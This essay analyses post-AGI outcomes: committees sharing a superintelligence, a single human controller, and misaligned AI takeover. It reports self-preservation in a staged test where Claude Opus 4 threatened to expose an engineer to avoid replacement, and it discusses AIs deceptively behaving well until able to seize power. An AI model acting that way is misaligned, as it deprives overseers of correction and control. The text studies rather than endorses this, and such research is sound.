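A member can also bargain by threatening to do something another member hates. Suppose North does not care about animals and South cares a great deal. North could threaten to breed billions of animals in misery unless South handed over some of its resources. If South gave in, it would lose resources. If it refused and North carried out the threat, the animals would suffer. Either way, South would probably think the world worse than if North had never existed.

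Even a few carried-out threats could do great damage, because on some moral views suffering counts for more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. Suppose North and South spend 99 of their 100 units on good things and one on carrying out a threat, and that one unit does 100 times as much harm as each of the others does good. The total is then 99 minus 100, a net loss of one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that, on many moral views, carried-out threats could remove most of the future's value. They say they have not studied the problem deeply. There is also little public research on it, partly because publicity might encourage threats.

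A committee that shares one superintelligence is in a better position to ban such threats than rival states that each have their own. No member could carry out a threat on this scale without the shared system, so the constitution could require the system to refuse. Members would still have to distinguish these threats from ordinary bargaining, such as a government saying it will vote against a proposal unless it gets something in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would accept a ban or that it would last, and a member that expected to profit from threats would have a reason to oppose it.

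### Votes and texts that settle nothing

Condorcet showed that majority voting can fail to produce a stable choice. Suppose three equal blocs must choose the system's first priority from longer lives, wild nature and new digital people. The first bloc ranks them in that order. The second prefers nature, then digital people, then longer lives. The third prefers digital people, then longer lives, then nature. Two of the three blocs therefore prefer longer lives to nature, two prefer nature to digital people, and two prefer digital people to longer lives. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, and a system that obeyed each new majority could keep changing direction.

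Intelsat for AGI would avoid such cycles if the United States had consistent preferences, since nothing could pass without American consent. But that veto could also prevent the committee from replacing whatever it had adopted first.

Committee members that cannot agree may settle for vague wording. The draft treaty defines beneficial AGI partly as AGI that helps people live "longer, happier and more flourishing lives". Every government could sign that, but it leaves open whether to extend the lives of existing people or create new happy people. By default the governing board would settle the question. If the board were deadlocked and the work continued, the system would have to act on its own interpretation. The committee would then have left the system a moral decision without checking whether it was fit to make one.

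A committee can also easily agree on something terrible for those without a seat. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot strike or protest. Future people cannot object either, and developers could design digital minds to enjoy servitude and never complain. Requiring unanimity would not help, because every member may benefit from the decision. Bargaining might help a little if one member cared about these beings and could get the others to treat them better in exchange for a small concession.

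A majority could also ban something it does not value but a minority values highly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the ban in most rich countries on MDMA and psychedelics, which someone who values only pleasure might see as the best goods available. So a constitution meant to preserve moral diversity would have to protect some unpopular uses of resources from a vote while still forbidding cruelty.

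### Letting a value-aligned system decide

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* as a visiting scholar at Forethought, proposes leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI. He wants systems that study moral arguments and change their values when they find good reasons to. He expects these systems to become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with an intelligence explosion.

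If there are objective moral truths, the systems would follow them. If not, they would act like a parliament of the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection, with seats in proportion to each theory's share of people. For example, 50% might be totalists, who want the greatest total welfare, 30% might hold a person-affecting view, which gives priority to people who exist anyway, and 20% might think a new life adds value only above some level of welfare. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steers would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. These guesses explain why he thinks ordinary human control would waste so much.

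The members of a divided committee might all agree to let a truth-seeking system decide, because each expects it to agree with them. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) proposed that the United States and China jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence aligned to the good, fearing that a lasting division of space between them would lead to war, threats and wasteful competition. Such an agreement holds only while the members are unsure what the system will conclude, because a government that expected to lose would want to change the system first.

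Before the handover, Bentham's Bulldog would require strong evidence that the systems were not secretly scheming. The systems would also need stable preferences, skill in philosophy, a willingness to keep revising their values and a good record on smaller decisions. Readers on Forethought's newsletter objected that nobody can grade a test of moral truth without already knowing the answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Their judgment would measure skill in argument, but philosophers who disagree about population ethics could not confirm that a system had solved it.

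Another reader asked why a system aligned with human values would accept a morality that contradicts them. That depends on what its makers align it with. A system that aims at moral truth could accept such a morality, but people might then be unable to tell its moral discoveries from misalignment. The parliament of theories avoids some of this problem but requires knowing what billions of people would believe after reflection. One reader doubted that such data exist, adding that people regularly misread his reasons for voting for Brexit.

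The most serious objection on the newsletter was that someone could capture the system. Companies and states can rewrite AI systems, so they could build a virtuous one, wait until society had handed it power, and then change its values. Bentham's Bulldog replied that a system under such influence would not be virtuous, but this does not answer the objection, because a system can be virtuous when it receives power and be changed later. His essay's better answer is to require agreement between the leading systems of several companies. This would make capture harder, though a conspiracy might need to involve only a few developers, and systems trained on similar data could make the same mistakes.

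Handing over decisions would also be a loss to the people who no longer make them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the default future would disenfranchise far more beings, since most future minds will probably be digital. He also proposes that humans keep the solar system and leave distant resources to the AIs' moral judgement. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She is concerned with roles such as judge, doctor and citizen, in which people owe each other a human decision. Her objection applies more strongly to decisions about human lives than to the use of empty galaxies, so the proposed division of space would partly answer it.

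A committee could instead take the system's advice and keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this with letting an amateur veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But unlike chess players, the committee's members do not agree on what counts as winning. A veto would also protect them if someone had tampered with the system.

Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. A trustworthy system would presumably comply, so the process would help if people changed their minds or the system admitted a mistake, but not if an untrustworthy system controlled the infrastructure. The committee would also need people who could still govern, and officials who had spent twenty years approving the system's proposals might no longer know how.

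## What a single controller would do with a superintelligence

A single controller does not have to bargain with anyone, so what the superintelligence does depends on that person's character and how power changes it. The most likely candidates are the chief executives of the leading AI companies and the leaders of states that could take over those companies.

### How far one person controls the leading companies

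Elon Musk comes closest to being a single controller. His rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class B holders elect most of the board. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which fund overseers objected that he would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls their votes, so he can't be removed without his consent.

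Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, divides control more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes, and that a trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the joint share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three of the other six for a majority. One of the six is his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. Financial Express calculates from the prospectus that his own shares carry only 1.6% of the total vote.

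Public investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but the founders cannot choose most of the directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace the whole board at once.

Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation has had the power to appoint the company's board since a restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI confidentially submitted its own draft prospectus in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so the filing did not disclose any new voting terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued at the time that a handful of companies or governments should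 not control AI (Business Today, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*), but this was a non-binding statement of intent.

### When the system obeys the chief executive

A board can dismiss a chief executive only because other people act on its decision. Engineers cancel the executive's passwords, guards refuse him entry and banks stop taking his instructions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its employees.

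If a superintelligence did the research, ran the computers and obeyed the chief executive, the chief executive could order it to ignore a dismissal by the board, and no employee's resignation would matter. Seth Herd argues more generally in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that a ruler's power is unlikely to depend on human loyalty if it is based on superintelligence. Shareholders would have even less control than directors, since they act mainly by electing the board.

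The voting rules therefore matter most before the system becomes that capable, while directors can still decide whose orders it will follow. They could require it to refuse certain orders unless the board approves them. That safeguard might matter more than a majority of the shares, if the chief executive could not remove it by retraining the system.

A head of state starts with an army, a police force and legal power over companies. An elected one also faces courts, a legislature and the next election, while a dictator would face few of these checks. In August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled that the US Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. But such a ruling works only if officials comply with it, and a president whose AI had replaced soldiers and civil servants would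 depend much less on their cooperation. Herd thinks whoever is US president at the time will probably make the crucial decisions, and he suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 election.

### Herd's case that secure power improves people

In 2026 Herd debated the question on LessWrong with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month, each strengthening his statement in response to the other's, and published their final statements still disagreeing.

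Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others more good than harm, and he thinks the vast majority are. He believes powerful people are somewhat worse than average but rarely sadistic. He attributes most of past rulers' cruelty to competition, ignorance and greed, and thinks a controller with a loyal superintelligence would be free of all three.

Most monarchs, and often their families, risked death or torture if they lost power. Herd thinks this kind of competition makes people worse. Rulers also made terrible decisions because their advisers were afraid or ambitious. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Herd thinks famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he notes the ratio depends on how one counts deaths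 that rulers foresaw and accepted.

Herd's main examples of greed are Leopold II of Belgium, whose agents brutalised the Congolese for rubber, and the Russian nobles who exploited their serfs most harshly when they faced financial ruin. He says everything he knows about late serfdom comes from asking two AI models, so that example needs checking.

A secure controller could make everybody else richer than kings with a single instruction while giving up almost nothing himself. Herd also expects the controller to become a better person. Over decades or centuries, he would talk to an honest superintelligence and to other people, hear himself called a tyrant, and ask whether his critics had a point. He could order the system to flatter him, but this would be harder than ordinary self-deception because he would remember giving the order. Herd expects most people to end up with "roughly libertarian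 utilitarianism", valuing other people's freedom and wellbeing while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. These figures exclude misalignment because they assume that one powerful person controls an obedient superintelligence for as long as that person wants. Herd admits that his guesses are unreliable and that he has found almost no other close analysis of the question.

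He calls a future "good" if both the people living in it and many of the most thoughtful people alive today would approve of it. The second condition matters because a controller with a superintelligence could manipulate everyone living under it into approving.

Even if the odds are right, the gamble may not be worth taking. With a 10% chance of a very bad outcome and a 90% chance of a good one, the expected value is negative if the bad outcome is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. With a 1% chance, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad. The outcome under a sadist with a superintelligence might well be more than nine times as bad, and perhaps more than 99 times as bad on moral views that give extra weight to suffering.

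### Why cousin_it expects mistreatment

The same history leads cousin_it to expect that those in power would mistreat everyone else. He argues that subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler had more power and less accountability. His best example is Leopold II, because the same man ruled two peoples with different protections. Leopold was good to the Belgians, who had a parliament and a constitution, and horrible to the Congolese, who had neither. But he also had more to gain from forced labour in the Congo, so the example does not separate the effect of power from the effect of profit.

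Herd's controller would not need anyone's labour. But cousin_it replies that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either, and that did not protect them. Herd answers that the settlers wanted their land, while a controller with whole galaxies to spare would have no such motive. cousin_it still worries that a controller rich enough to support any creatures he likes could design new ones that he prefers to people. He might also keep the people he liked and discard the rest.

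Wealth would not remove ideological motives. A controller who sincerely wanted to help everyone might subject gay people to conversion therapy, or try to remake human nature as the Soviet Union hoped to do, and his subjects would have no way to refuse.

The debaters also disagree about whether rulers would accept an AI adviser that questioned them. cousin_it thinks they never would, because they want a yes-man. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on its use. Herd partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that people avoid those who raise painful questions and may tell their superintelligence to be sycophantic.

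The Chinese famine of 1959–61 suggests that a single controller's power to silence critics is a serious problem. Ignorance explains part of the disaster, but Mao also punished a man who told him the truth. His defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward at a party meeting in the summer of 1959, and Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign. A superintelligence would not fear dismissal, but it would have to obey if its controller ordered it to stop arguing.

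A critic of Herd's longer essay objected that he had shown only that powerful people hurt others for pleasure or profit, which is ordinary evil. Herd replied that profit would no longer motivate someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else. His reply deals with profit but not pleasure. Someone who enjoys being obeyed or feared wants something from other people that even unlimited goods couldn't replace.

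### Whether a ruler would bother to reflect

Several readers on LessWrong doubted that Herd's ruler would improve. One argued that comfort makes people complacent. In this commenter's view, people usually make moral progress because something has gone wrong in their lives, and many try entertainment and consumption first. A superintelligence could keep providing new distractions forever, so the ruler would need a strong desire to leave their comfort zone. The commenter thought that this desire, though not necessarily uncommon, competes with other desires and that people easily slip back into comfort.

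The same commenter imagined granting a three-year-old's every wish. If the child's brain matured only when the child asked for it, the result would depend on a toddler's whims, and nobody would expect a wise adult to emerge. An adult ruler has more experience, but could also avoid every challenge that might lead to further growth.

The commenter also questioned whether more time would help. If the ruler has a one in 10,000 chance each day of making a wish that starts serious moral reflection, the chance of this happening within a century is about 97%. But if there is an equal daily chance of a wish that permanently ends the ruler's interest in reflecting, such as a request for unshakable contentment, the good wish comes first only half the time, however long the ruler lives. If the bad wish is twice as likely, the good one comes first a third of the time. Herd's optimism therefore requires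 irreversible mistakes to be much rarer than good decisions, and a long reign does not make them rarer.

The adviser's framing could also affect where the ruler's reflection leads. A system trained to look for inconsistencies might point out that today's order conflicts with yesterday's and steer the ruler towards a coherent moral theory. Another might tell the ruler, perhaps correctly, that Confucianism or Christianity would make them happier. So whoever trained the system could influence the future more than the ruler it obeys.

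Herd answered that the ruler's values would not need to change, because ordinary goodwill, together with great intelligence and power, would be enough. This answer is simpler, but it does not fit well with his longer essay, which mainly argues that outcomes will depend more on long reflection than on the ruler's initial values. Goodwill on average can also allow persecution, since a ruler who wished 95% of humanity well and hated the other 5% would still count as basically good under Herd's definition.

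Another reader said that many people who live in safety still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might reshape culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed this was a real concern. He thinks the easiest way to become popular would be to give people what they want, though he acknowledges that a ruler could instead have the system alter people's minds.

### One controller or many rivals

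Both debaters would prefer not to build an obedient superintelligence. cousin_it would rather build no powerful AI, or else one that follows human morality instead of a particular person. Herd favours a slowdown or pause and thinks a value-aligned system would be better. But Herd believes the current path probably leads to one of two options that neither debater wants, so they are comparing those two.

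He prefers one controller to many because AI can create new kinds of power. He compares AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. If many people had systems able to invent weapons and build better AI, the first person willing to attack might win, so the most vicious would have an advantage. Preventing this would require monitoring every computer and factory, and whoever did the monitoring would have the concentrated power that distributing AI widely was meant to avoid.

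cousin_it replies that everyone else's technology would improve as well. One person's AI could cure a virus that another person's AI had designed, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's. He also points to India, which had repeated famines under British rule that he says stopped with independence. But China had its worst famine without any foreign ruler, so the Indian case is better evidence for accountable government than for dispersed power.

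Herd objects that defence would have to win in every kind of conflict. If there were 20 kinds, and defence had an independent 95% chance of winning in each, it would have only a 36% chance of winning in all of them. The numbers are invented, and good general defences would make the chances less independent, but the basic worry is reasonable.

Herd's preference also depends on the risk of misalignment, because more developers racing towards superintelligence would mean more opportunities for one to build a system that nobody controls. He says that without this danger he would be undecided between concentration and wide access.

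The single controller in this argument need not be one person. Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer, and much better if a democratic process directed it. If each candidate has a 5% chance of being a truly horrible ruler, giving one person control carries a 5% risk. If five people with independent chances decided by majority vote, the risk that most of them were horrible would be about 0.1%. The real figure would be higher if the same ruthless contest had selected all five, or if one of them could dominate the others. Still, on Herd's own assumptions, a committee that shares one superintelligence looks better than one person controlling it.

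### Experiments on power and selfishness

No experiment has given anyone secure and unlimited power, but some have tested parts of Herd's theory. *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010), by the psychologists Jon Maner and Nicole Mead, is the most favourable to him. In five experiments, leaders of small groups mostly acted in the group's interest, but when they might lose their position, those with a strong desire for dominance withheld useful information and excluded a highly skilled member. This suggests that insecurity causes some abuses of power.

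In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), however, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders with more power made more selfish choices. Leaders in their games decided how much real money they and their followers received, and could take more for themselves by making the group as a whole poorer. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often if they had more followers or more freedom of choice. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Honest people made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

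The leaders had complete discretion over the payments, so fear of losing power is a poor explanation for their behaviour. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that security alone makes people generous. Herd could rightly reply that the leaders were competing with their followers for scarce money, which his ruler would never need to do.

*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. People who felt powerful behaved more selfishly if being moral was not central to their identity, and less selfishly if it was. If this also holds at a much larger scale, absolute power would widen the differences between good and bad controllers, and the choice of person would matter even more.

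### Who reaches the top, and how much it matters

Herd's 1–10% risk depends on how often truly horrible people gain power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They treat these traits, and a manipulative tendency called Machiavellianism, as matters of degree. Many people enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but few would kill former friends to consolidate their power, and Althaus and Baumann call only those few malevolent.

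Famous tyrants show how much harm sadistic people can do in power, but we can't infer from them what share of leaders are sadistic. Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most other beings, and agrees that they are overrepresented in powerful positions. If 1% of people are sadistic and they are ten times as likely as others to reach the top, they would make up about 9% of leaders, close to Herd's upper limit of 10%. If they are thirty times as likely, they would make up 23%. Nobody has a good estimate of how much more likely they are to lead AI companies or governments in an AI race, so the share could be higher than 10%.

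*Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) measured how much individual rulers affect economic growth. It examined 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths is mostly unrelated to the economy, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. A one standard deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, and the effect was strongest under autocrats with few constraints.

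Some of that variation comes from differences in competence, which a superintelligent adviser would reduce. Differences in what rulers want would remain and would probably have larger effects. Even Stalin had to work through officials who misunderstood orders and soldiers who needed food, while a superintelligence could carry out its controller's wishes almost exactly.

Evidence about insecure rulers therefore applies only partly to a secure one. Herd is right that secure power would remove fear of overthrow and the need to extract wealth. But rulers have also treated people well because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and security would remove that need too. Herd himself says that the ruler's treatment of others would depend entirely on what the ruler wanted.

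He finds it encouraging that most people are kind to their children and pets, over whom they have a lot of power. Pets are the closer comparison, since children grow up and leave. Most owners care for their animals, but they also decide where the animals live and whether they reproduce, and breeders have produced dogs that struggle to breathe because people like flat faces. A controller with similar affection for humanity might keep everyone comfortable and still make choices for them that they would hate.

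The controller would also have to become secure first. In the early months, the controller might still have rivals to defeat and opponents to fear, the conditions that Herd blames for past cruelty. He thinks this period could be rough but that the long run matters more. However, the early period could affect the long run, because an insecure ruler could give the superintelligence irreversible orders before having any chance to improve.

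## What a misaligned superintelligence would do

Nobody controls a misaligned superintelligence, so the outcome depends on the goals it acquired in training and on whether people obstruct them. Forecasts range from human extinction to a future that still contains a good deal of value.

### Extinction, survival and what might be left

*The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development. Nate Soares of MIRI argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if a system does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Its factories might boil the oceans, for example.

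Ryan Greenblatt thinks extinction is less likely than that. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die on average, with a 25% chance that everyone would. He counts people as dead if a system rewrites their minds against their will.

Greenblatt's main reason for thinking the AIs might spare people is that doing so would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very weak preference for human survival might therefore be enough. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have some such preference, either from training or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for sparing people. He also sees a 20% chance that a weak preference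 would not be enough, for instance because several AIs were racing each other and none could risk the delay. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance (85% × 80%) that the AIs would have such a preference and that it would be enough.

After some adjustments, he puts the risk of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. The rest of the extinction risk comes in roughly equal parts from the chance that the AIs would actively want people dead and from the takeover itself. A weaker system might kill more people than a stronger one, because it would have more difficulty securing power without killing them.

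A reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who could make a system value actual human lives would probably have prevented the takeover too. Another reader expected either few deaths or nearly total ones, because people would fight once they saw the oceans starting to boil, which would give the system a reason to exterminate them. This reader's overall estimate was that about 89% of people would die if a takeover occurred. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. None of these figures rests on data, and survivors would have lost control of the future in any case. Greenblatt doubts that moderate differences between the estimates should change anyone's plans.

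Any survivors might not enjoy what remained. Greenblatt mentions people living in a shelter on a ruined Earth or as digital copies of their brains. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, go further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A system that liked people might edit them to suit its taste, as humans might edit the deadliest mosquitoes out of nature. If it cared about people getting what they want, it might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. A system with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

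Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. The examples show that most conceivable ways of caring about people would turn out badly. But the systems that training produces aren't a random sample of the conceivable ones, and the main disagreement is about how strongly training favours systems that care about people in the right way.

Forethought's *Better Futures* notes that people who work on preventing catastrophes often treat misaligned takeover as worth roughly nothing, much like extinction. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) are less sure in *The importance of AI character*. They think a system that seized power might still have some good values and reflect on what it values. If developers taught a system to value happy lives but failed to make it accept correction, it might push humanity aside and then fill space with happy minds. This future could be good in terms of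 long-run value, but it would fail completely on freedom from domination.

### Davidson's case against the human

The possibility of a partly good AI takeover is central to Davidson's comparison. He argues that evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and that ordinary life often does the same because other people can't read their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can monitor a model much more closely and try to reward only good behaviour, and they put great effort into rewarding models for being helpful, harmless and honest. Davidson thinks this has made current models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and that future models will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

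He also thinks that people are more likely than AIs to be cruel for its own sake. A person who seized the world might want revenge on old enemies or enjoy other people's suffering. An AI that wanted to cover the planet with laboratories would have no such motive, and developers will try not to reward cruelty in training. If he is right, the worst human futures could be worse than an empty universe. An indifferent AI would usually produce something closer to an empty universe, unless it hurt people to carry out a threat.

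Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. A human ruler might handle threats badly, or fail to contain a technology that lets anyone cause a catastrophe. He expects an AI capable of taking over the world to avoid such blunders, but concedes that a human who followed an AI's advice would do equally well. A single controller with an obedient superintelligence would have excellent advice available, so a misaligned AI would be more competent only than a ruler who ignored that advice.

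Davidson expects that a misaligned system would want some things that humans recognise as worthwhile. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn, such as friendship or health, and that developers will largely succeed in getting AIs to aim for the good ones. He accepts that an AI's values might change in strange ways as it learned more, but notes that human values have changed too, and that someone a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good.

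### His own doubts

Davidson's main reservation is that a takeover would be evidence that alignment had gone wrong. His second is about how developers will train future systems. Internet text is running out, so he expects a growing share of training to consist of tasks such as programming and AI research, which software sets and marks automatically. This training rewards whatever makes a system productive, so a system might come to like well-organised code and steady progress, or dislike a clock that shows a project running late.

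None of these drives is malicious, but a superintelligence that had little else might spend the future on efficient projects that benefit nobody. Davidson still expects such systems to keep some of the decency they were trained to have, so they would create a lot of value but also waste large parts of the future. The balance might depend on the system's job, since developers would probably give a counselling system far more training in kindness than a logistics system.

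He suggests changing the tasks. A programming system could train in a virtual company with colleagues and customers, rather than alone in a simulation that checks only whether the code runs. Assessors could sometimes check how it treated the colleagues and customers. This might make a takeover less likely, and the outcome less bad if one occurred.

He also weakens his case against humans by granting, as Herd does, that a secure ruler amid abundance would have less reason to mistreat people. He still leans towards AI takeover as the less bad of the two.

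### How selection can reverse the ranking

Even if AIs are better than people on average, the AIs that seize power might be worse than the people who do. Davidson makes this point with a sketch of two bell curves. Putting invented numbers on the curves shows what the conclusion depends on.

Suppose moral quality follows a normal distribution. Humans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. AIs are better on average, with a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviation is 2 because nobody knows much about future systems' values. If anyone below −1 would seize power given the chance, then 16% of humans and 23% of AIs would do so.

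The average of the part of a normal distribution below a threshold *t* is

μ − σ × φ(*a*) / Φ(*a*), where *a* = (*t* − μ) / σ.

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *a*, and Φ is the share of the curve below *a*. For humans, *a* is −1, and the average usurper scores 0 − 1 × 0.242 / 0.159, or about −1.5. For AIs, *a* is −0.75, and the average usurper scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.301 / 0.227, or about −2.2. The average AI usurper therefore scores lower than the average human usurper, even though AIs have a higher mean overall.

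This reversal happens because AIs vary more than humans do. If they varied only as much as humans, AI usurpers would average −1.4, slightly better than human usurpers.

But people probably need to be unusually ruthless to seize the world. Davidson expects anyone who does it to be self-obsessed, with narcissistic or psychopathic traits. If human usurpers come only from below −2, the worst 2.3% of people, they average −2.4 and again come out worse. The tipping point is a cutoff of about −1.75, which corresponds to roughly the worst 4% of people.

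Davidson then questions the threshold, arguing that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human correction and respects rules, and less on how good its long-term goals are. An AI with excellent goals might take over because it thought it could achieve them faster that way. A takeover is therefore only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

To include this in the model, suppose that a separate trait, restraint, determines who seizes power, and that the same 16% of humans and 23% of AIs have too little of it. The correlation between restraint and moral quality can range from 0, where neither helps predict the other, to 1, where each predicts the other exactly. The effect of selection is proportional to this correlation.

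| Who seizes power | Average human usurper | Average AI usurper |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone below −1 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Humans below −2, AIs below −1 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| Those lacking restraint, correlation 0.3 for both | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Those lacking restraint, correlation 0.6 for humans and 0.3 for AIs | −0.9 | −0.3 |

If the correlation is the same for AI and human usurpers, AI usurpers are preferable whenever it is below about 0.44. The correlation may well be higher for humans, since a person who overthrows every government would usually have to betray or kill people to do it.

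The model cannot show which takeover is worse, because nobody knows the real means, spreads or correlations. It also puts two very different failures on one scale. A score of −4 might mean torture under a human and a lifeless universe under an AI, and on some moral views the first is far worse.

### Objections from LessWrong

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied on LessWrong that Davidson's view is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Difficulty affects both the chance of a takeover and how bad the system's values would be afterwards. Hubinger thought alignment might be easy enough if developers trained systems only on text and a little human feedback. He did not expect them to, and thought that heavy training on results, which OpenAI had used for its o1 model, would make alignment much harder. Developers have since relied far more on such training,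 which strengthens his objection. Another commenter answered that the choice of training data would still largely determine a system's values.

A related objection is that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a very capable system's goals. Whatever its goals, the system would have reason to behave well until it could take over, because developers would change it if it behaved badly. Training would then reward kind systems and patient, hostile ones equally. The commenter who raised this objection expects a capable system's goals to be close to random, and seeing it take over would hardly change that estimate.

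Others disputed Davidson's claim that an AI's goals would be recognisable. One pointed out that networks often learn something other than what their trainers intended, such as a network that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers. This example shows that developers can miss the goal they aim at, but a ruler is still a human concept. The objector conceded this, and called the belief that more complex systems would learn less recognisable goals an intuition without strong evidence.

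The commenter who recalled earlier discussions of the question, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, thought Davidson's arguments support the opposite of his conclusion and make human takeover look better in expectation, with significant uncertainty. That is a fair reading for someone who expects alignment failures to be thorough. Davidson's conclusion requires them to be partial, so that a system rejects human control but keeps much of the decency its makers tried to teach it.

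Several readers thought humans in control would be safer than a misaligned system because almost no one wants humanity to die out. They argued that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want to see others cower. One reader replied that past conquerors needed other people to stay in power, and that if Hitler had not needed them, he might have replaced more than 95% of humanity with people or machines he preferred. This reader added that AI companions could be funnier and more loyal than any human subject. The first group answered that extinction is permanent, while even a horrible regime can change if people survive.

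A human dictatorship may be easier to recover from than a misaligned superintelligence, because dictators have always died eventually and some have changed their minds. But a dictator with a superintelligence could ask it for immortality and for advice on making the regime permanent, so recovery would be easier only if he didn't do so early.

Distance might also limit a dictator's harm. One commenter expected life to be bad near the ruler and mostly good elsewhere, because few power-hungry people care what happens in other galaxies. Another thought a selfish ruler would send machines to collect those galaxies' energy so that he could live as long as physics allows, leaving no room there for anyone else.

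One reader noted that alignment work matters most in worlds where developers barely succeed or barely fail. A system that only just escaped control is more likely than the average misaligned one to have kept some human values, so the failures most relevant to someone deciding whether to work on alignment would be less bad than the average failure.

### Whether current models are as decent as they seem

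Davidson's argument starts from the good behaviour of existing models. Barnett had made a similar case about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He accepted that its apparent ethics might be fake, but thought it more plausible that the training had worked and carried over to new situations, as training usually does.

Laboratory games gave this view some early support. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and human participants about 37%. But models differed a lot. In a game about donating to strangers, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to. The models also had no money to win or lose, so they gave up nothing by being generous.

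Developers' assessments from 2025 are more mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported little sign of systematic deception or hidden goals. But in one staged test, the model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair, even when it read that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and with more options it preferred milder ones, such as pleading with decision-makers. The result is therefore weak evidence about everyday behaviour. It is more worrying as evidence about takeover, because a system with a chance to seize power would also be in an unusual situation with a lot at stake.

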